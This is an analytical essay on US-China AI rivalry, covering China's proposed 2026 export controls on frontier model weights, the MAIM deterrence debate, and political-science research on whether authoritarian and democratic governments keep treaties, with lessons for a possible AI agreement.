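On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the export control list that already covered rare earth processing. ChinaTalk describes that list as a set of dependencies that Beijing can weaponize. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

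The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models that pass the second test, including Kimi K3. The third test is vague because rankings differ and the draft does not say which ranking applies. The proposal would also completely ban some exports, including AI agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

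The controls have two exemptions that matter for countries that depend on Chinese AI. They don't cover technology that is already public, so they would not affect published weights. They also don't cover the use of a model through an app or an online connection. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a restricted model but might not be allowed to run its own copy, so Beijing could cut off access later. American companies that keep their weights secret can cut off their customers in the same way.

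China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China used to import technology but now has some of its own to protect. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, sees the draft export controls as a new way for Beijing to restrict exports despite the truce, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026).

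All these motives are plausible, and Washington also controls AI exports for both security and advantage. The draft offers automatic licences for some open-source work, so it does not prove that China plans to withhold its models. But it would give the government a legal way to end the openness that makes a Chinese lead less worrying.

### Accepting terms, catching up and joining with allies

A democracy that had fallen behind could accept China's terms. This might be reasonable if China asked for common safety tests in exchange for access to its models, and if the democracy could leave the deal later. Giving up chip factories or research would be much riskier, because China could then demand more and the democracy would have no way to recover.

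The United States would probably try to catch up, and it would be an unusually strong follower. American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, which in Gan's model greatly shortens the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing. They could also learn from published Chinese models. Catching up would take longer if China kept advancing, and the United States might neglect safety in its hurry. China would also have a stronger reason to strike early if it expected to lose its lead.

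Smaller democracies could not catch up alone, but together they control much of what is needed to build AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and Japan supplies essential materials. By pooling compute and research with the United States, these democracies could shorten a Chinese lead. They would also need some assurance that the United States would share the resulting models and not use them against its partners, or they might end up depending on the United States instead of China.

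### Deterrence by threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to stop a leader without trusting its promises. If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before the leader can attack.

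Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) argue that states would threaten each other's AI projects anyway, because none could safely let a rival be the only one with superintelligence. They want to make those threats more predictable. Under their proposal, governments would discuss what they consider intolerable, especially fully automated AI research, and respond to it in steps, starting with mild interference. Each side would also let the other see enough of its work to prevent panic.

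Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, who criticised the plan earlier with two colleagues at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are vulnerable because they rely on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

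Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the plan partly because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose winning is worth 100 and a sabotaged project wastes effort worth 5. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, trying is still worth 16 on average (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 5), while not trying is worth nothing. Rivals would need a more than 95 per cent chance of stopping the project to make the attempt pointless. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow the project, make it more expensive, and reveal the intentions of a state that pressed on.

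The most serious problem is deciding when to act. Progress could depend on a new algorithm, which satellites cannot detect, so a government might miss a breakthrough or mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one. If analysts raised a false alarm in 2 per cent of months, the chance of at least one in five years would be 70 per cent. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check. They also think that a threat can work without an exact threshold, but a vague threshold gives a nervous government more room for error.

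These dangers would probably be greater if China led. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese companies are harder for foreign spies to penetrate than American ones, and that China might spread false information to hide its progress. If the new export controls led Chinese companies to publish less, the United States would have to judge a more advanced rival with less evidence. MAIM looks like a poor plan to rely on, though it may describe what frightened governments would do.

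Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI and make themselves harder to hurt. They would protect power grids and hospitals, spread out important systems, and preserve their ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience and defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Each country would have reason to doubt the other's promise, but it can strengthen its own defences without trusting the other, and those defences are useful whichever country leads.

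Better defences would offer limited protection if China lost control of its AI. Democracies could lower that risk by sharing their safety research with China, although some of it might also help China build more capable AI.

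## Whether authoritarian governments keep their agreements

A large enough shift in power can make any rival's promise hard to believe, whether or not the rival holds elections. Political scientists' studies of military disputes, alliances and treaties only partly support the common assumption that an authoritarian government's promise is less reliable than a democracy's. These studies compare forms of government, not technological leaders and followers, so their findings are relevant to China whether it stays behind in AI or takes the lead.

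### Why a democracy's promise might be worth more

The best-known argument is about audience costs, the domestic political penalties a leader suffers for breaking a public promise. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which two leaders can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Suppose a leader who does not intend to fight threatens a neighbour over an island worth 10. If the penalty for backing down is 1, bluffing is worthwhile whenever the neighbour has more than a 9 per cent chance of giving way. If the penalty is 10, that chance must be above 50 per cent. Leaders who face higher penalties therefore bluff less, which gives the neighbour more reason to believe their threats. Fearon expected democracies to make more believable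 threats, since voters can remove a leader who backs down.

This applies only partly to arms agreements. Voters who would be ashamed to see their president back down in a crisis may not mind if he quietly outmanoeuvres an adversary.

In *Reliable Partners*, a 2003 book on two centuries of relations between democracies, Lipson credits institutions as well as voters for democracies keeping their agreements. Outsiders can scrutinise a democracy's politics, which makes it hard for the government to deceive them, and constitutional rules limit what its leaders can do. An American treaty, for example, needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a president who wins it has shown that the promise has support beyond his own circle. Lipson accepts that openness weakens a democracy's bargaining position. He calls the overall benefit a "contracting advantage", but he claims it for agreements between democracies,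 and in talks between the United States and China only the American side would have it.

### Dictators who can lose their jobs

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many dictators are more vulnerable than this reasoning assumes. Senior officials can punish a leader too, if they can plot without his police finding out and their own careers would survive his fall. Foreigners must also be able to see that he is at risk. Khrushchev was in this position. He had no police force of his own, the men who removed him in 1964 first secured the KGB's support, and nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards. Saddam Hussein's ministers could hardly have done the same, because he controlled the intelligence services and gave the top offices to relatives and loyal associates.

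Weeks tested the idea on more than 1,500 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. In each one, a state threatened or used force, and Weeks looked at whether the target responded with military action. Targets should resist less often when they believe the threat. At first Weeks got the usual result, that targets resist democracies less often than autocracies. The gap mostly disappeared when she separated the kinds of autocracy and accounted for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

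| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
| Single-party state | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime, in which one ruler controls the police and top appointments | 48% |

By this measure the Soviet Union after Stalin could commit itself about as well as the United States could.

Later work has cast doubt on both sides of the debate. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected that the usual records were unsuitable for the question. Using their own set of military threats, they found no relationship between a country's form of government and the success of its threats. A reanalysis in 2017 corrected errors in the dispute records that Weeks and others had used, and found no difference between regimes in how often targets resisted. If that is right, bad data produced both the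 apparent democratic advantage and the apparent gap between single-party and personalist rule. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* still finds that a free press, the rules for removing leaders and old rivalries affect how large a penalty a leader faces for backing down.

Citizens of authoritarian states at least say they dislike empty threats and promises. *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes* (Smetana 2025) found this attitude in Russia. In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, people disapproved when their government abandoned a threat or a commitment, partly because they feared for China's reputation. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two other experiments in which Chinese citizens disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague bluster.

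If promises work the same way, a precise, published limit on AI would bind Beijing more than the unwritten understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. Even then, the government would face a backlash at home only for breaches the public heard about, and its censors strongly influence what the public hears.

### Who keeps treaties, and who signs them

Alliances are a better test of whether governments keep their word, because anyone can see whether a country fought for its ally. Yet estimates of the average differ. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found 50 per cent. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) used updated data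 and different coding rules and found about two thirds. Because coding rules can move the average this much, small differences between kinds of government deserve little weight.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. It finds that autocracies were more likely to end an alliance early after a leader took office with the backing of different groups in society from those that had supported the previous leader, while such changes had no effect in democracies. This is the best evidence for the institutional argument, because democracies change leaders often and might be expected to change their alliances too.

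An alliance may last only because nobody has tested it, and Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, warn against treating durability as reliability. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, attribute the apparent reliability of democracies to geography. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions such as Western Europe, where allies seldom have to fight for each other and so have few chances to break their word. After accounting for how dangerous a country's surroundings are, Nieman and Gibler find that democracies are no more reliable than other states. In 1938, for example, democratic France abandoned its democratic ally Czechoslovakia. The United States and China would be making promises about AI in a dangerous setting, where this work suggests that any government is least likely to keep its word.

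Whether a government keeps its agreements seems to depend more on the kind of autocracy than on autocracy itself. In *Can You Trust a Dictator*, Chyzh (2014) found that most autocracies differ slightly or not at all from democracies in signing agreements and complying with them. The exceptions are rulers who personally dominate a party-based regime, whom Chyzh calls bosses. Bosses sign more agreements than democracies do but are less likely to comply with them, and other governments are less likely to keep an agreement with a boss than one with a democracy. Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) found that single-party governments cooperate more than personalist and military ones.

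*Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020), a review of this research, argues that the form of government still matters. Democratic leaders can sometimes escape their constraints, but less easily and safely than autocrats can, and autocrats can sometimes create constraints on themselves, but less easily and safely than democratic leaders can.

All the figures on compliance are weak evidence that treaties change behaviour, because governments mostly sign up to what they already intend to do. Suppose that, with or without a treaty, 60 governments out of 100 would respect some limit and 40 would not. If 55 of the willing governments and five of the others sign, 92 per cent of the signatories will comply, compared with about 13 per cent of the rest, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. A limit on frontier AI would require both the United States and China to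 do something they would otherwise not do, so a good record on easier treaties is little evidence of how either would treat it.

Some governments even sign agreements they intend to break. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) argues that dictators join the convention and then violate it to show domestic opponents how far they will go to keep power. An AI treaty would give governments a different reason to sign in bad faith, since a government could use it to slow a rival while secretly continuing its own work, as the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program after the ban.

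However, autocracies sign investment treaties more readily than democracies and seem to comply with them more. By 2013, foreign investors had brought 15 arbitration cases against Canada and 19 against Mexico, but none against Qatar or Belarus. Autocracies apparently keep promises quite well when they want what the other side offers and cannot hide a breach. An investor notices immediately when a government seizes a factory, and other investors can take their money elsewhere.

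### What outsiders can see

Willingness to comply is different from the ability to show compliance, and the form of government greatly affects the latter. In an example with invented numbers, an open country and a closed one each cheat on a fifth of their agreements. Inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of catching each breach. Journalists, courts and employees have an independent 60 per cent chance of exposing a breach in the open country, but only a 10 per cent chance in the closed one. Overall, 72 per cent of the open country's breaches become known, compared with 37 per cent of the closed country's. A historian would find breaches in about 14 per cent of the open country's agreements and 7 per cent of the closed country's, and might wrongly conclude that the closed country cheated half as often.

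Large studies of treaty compliance may overstate how often closed states comply when breaches are easy to hide. Studies of alliances largely avoid this problem because broken alliance commitments are usually hard to hide. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to whether closed states would keep to limits on secret research.

Equal inspection rights also give unequal assurance. If each government began by seeing a 20 per cent chance that the other was cheating, a period in which no violation came to light would lower the estimated chance to under 7 per cent that the open country was cheating, but only to about 14 per cent that the closed one was. Inspectors in the closed country would need a 69 per cent chance of catching a violation, instead of 30 per cent, to make up for the missing journalists and courts.

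Even in an open democracy, violations can take years to come to light. Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins in 1970, but CIA employees kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, a tiny amount compared with the Soviet programme's stocks. The public learned of it five years later, when a Senate committee investigated the agency. An American AI project in a classified data centre might stay hidden for as long.

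### Terms for a country that is hard to see into

A treaty could give inspectors more rights in China than in the United States, but Beijing would probably compare this to the unequal treaties that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. Both countries might instead start with the same number of inspections and earn reductions by supplying other evidence, such as electricity records or free access to engineers. An open country would earn reductions sooner, but the same rule would apply to both. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, similarly makes fewer routine visits to countries that accept its wider inspection powers and have convinced it that they have no undeclared nuclear material.

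Small first steps reduce what either side can lose before it learns how the other behaves. Suppose a deal is worth 20 to China if it complies and 30 if it cheats. If the whole deal is carried out at once, China gains more by cheating. If the two countries divide it into ten stages, each worth 2 to China if it complies and 3 if it cheats, cheating in the first stage gains China an extra 1 but forfeits the 18 that the later stages would bring. Cheating still pays at the last stage, and a government that foresees this may cheat at the one before, so the arrangement works better without a fixed end. It also fails if a single stage could give the cheater a decisive strategic advantage.

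Concessions should be reversible where possible. If the United States wanted to reward China for compliance, it could let Chinese companies rent time on American chips abroad rather than buy the chips, and end the rentals as soon as it discovered a violation. Shared training methods are much harder to take back. A warning channel, or a limit that satellites can check, avoids the difficulty because it needs no inspectors.

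### American promises seen from Beijing

The United States is easier to observe than China, but observers can also see how often its policy changes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, so that each country remained exposed to the other's retaliation. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave, and it did so six months later, as the treaty allowed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018. The United States has also twice joined the Paris climate agreement and then left it after a change of president.

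These withdrawals seem to contradict the finding of Leeds and colleagues that changes of power don't disturb a democracy's alliances. Part of the explanation is that President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate, so the next president could legally undo it alone. But ratification would not have guaranteed the deal's survival. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by a large majority, and Bush still left it without another vote. An alliance also has supporters in the armed forces and in Congress who would fight to keep it, whereas a limit on American weapons has fewer such supporters.

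An open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other side knows about it and can respond. But it can leave a government that complied worse off. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete before the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018. An authoritarian state would therefore have as much reason as a democracy to insist on reversible concessions.

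China signed the Iran deal, and the sanctions Trump restored also threatened Chinese companies that traded with Iran. China was not a party to the ABM Treaty but benefited from it, because the treaty limited American missile defences that could have threatened China's small nuclear arsenal. Wu Riqiang, an arms control scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, has written about China's fear that such defences could leave it unable to retaliate. In 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman said the United States had become addicted to quitting groups and scrapping treaties. Chinese officials and scholars commonly conclude that an American commitment may not outlast the president who made it, and that China's own forces are a safer guarantee.

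That is partly an excuse, since China had long refused to join nuclear arms talks for reasons of its own, but the record still makes the lesson hard to dispute. The pattern extends beyond the United States. Stockholm University's *Research project Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)* starts from the observation that democracies have usually cooperated more, but that several have recently reduced their support for international organisations while autocracies have increased theirs.

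Congress could make an American promise on AI more durable by writing the limits into law, which a president cannot repeal alone. The American legislation that Amodei proposed in November would therefore be useful in diplomacy as well as at home. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and a ten-year agreement signed in 2026 would have to last through three presidential elections.

### China's own record

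China entered most arms control agreements late, and its behaviour improved after it joined. Before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, China helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and in 1995 a Chinese state company was still selling Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges. Under American pressure, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards, and it seems largely to have kept that promise. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared its former production plants and has let in international inspectors. This is a useful precedent for AI, although the inspectors have mostly visited sites that China itself declared.

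China's record on nuclear testing is harder to judge. It has announced no test since July 1996 and has signed the treaty banning all tests but, like the United States, has not ratified it. In February 2026 an American official accused China of setting off a secret explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to avoid detection. China denied this, and the organisation that monitors the ban said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Outsiders can't tell whether China cheated or the United States was mistaken, and each government can use the episode as evidence against the other.

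China cut tariffs and rewrote many laws after it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. When it has lost a WTO case, it has usually changed its rules, though sometimes slowly. It did so with its rare earth quotas. The WTO ruled against China's treatment of foreign payment card companies in 2012, but none of them got permission to process payments in the Chinese currency until American Express did in 2020. In the January 2020 trade deal with the first Trump administration, China promised to buy 200 billion dollars more in American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at 2017 levels. It bought less than 60 per cent of the promised total. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but the target was also unrealistic, and China had agreed to it to stop a tariff war.

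The closest precedent for an AI agreement may be the September 2015 promise by Presidents Xi and Obama that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Chinese intrusions fell for a time, but American officials later accused China of resuming them. FireEye, an American security company, found that the decline had begun about a year before the promise. China may therefore have promised to limit hacking that it was already cutting back for other reasons, and resumed it when those reasons changed.

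China has been least willing to comply where territory is at stake. In 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, although it had ratified the convention under which the tribunal acted. The United States similarly refused in 1986 to accept the World Court's judgment that it had acted illegally against Nicaragua. Both look like great powers that follow rules only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Keeping limits on frontier AI would require a large sacrifice, and a government could easily break them undetected, so China's better record on tariffs and chemical weapons is only modestly reassuring.

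### One-man rule under Xi

After Mao's death, the Communist Party tried to prevent another ruler from gathering so much power. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, and two leaders in a row, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, handed power to their successors. In those years China was a fairly clear example of a single-party state, a type that Weeks found to be as credible as a democracy.

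Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, began a third term as party leader in 2022 and filled the party's top committee with his allies. Since October 2025 he has also expelled one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces and placed the other under investigation. In the classification Weeks used, two signs of a personalist regime are that the ruler personally controls the security forces and that high office depends on his favour. China now seems to show both, though the party still reaches every town and controls most political careers. Weeks counted regimes that mix personal and party rule as personalist, and a ruler who dominates a strong party is close to what Chyzh calls a boss.

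That would put China among the governments with the worst compliance record in Chyzh's study. The finding deserves some caution, because most personalist rulers have governed much weaker countries than China, and the corresponding difference in how targets respond to threats disappeared in the 2017 reanalysis. The purges also raise a more direct concern, because officials who fear for their careers may not tell Xi that a laboratory has broken an agreement.

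A ruler whom nobody can stop can also make a large concession quickly. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that in autocracies without real elections, doves should be better than hawks at making peace with rivals. An elected dove has to persuade voters that he isn't giving too much away. An autocrat faces less of this pressure, so his own wish to cooperate matters more. Gorbachev fits this argument. If Goldfien is right, whether China accepts limits on AI depends heavily on what Xi himself believes about its dangers.

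Whether China keeps an agreement also depends on who succeeds Xi Jinping. Xi is 73 and has named no successor, and the results of Leeds and colleagues suggest that an autocracy's commitments are most at risk when power passes to a leader with different supporters. Under a ten-year agreement, the United States would have to plan for a Chinese succession as carefully as China would plan for American elections. Short terms with regular renewal would limit the damage if a new leader in either country withdrew, but each renewal would also give a new leader an easy opportunity to withdraw.
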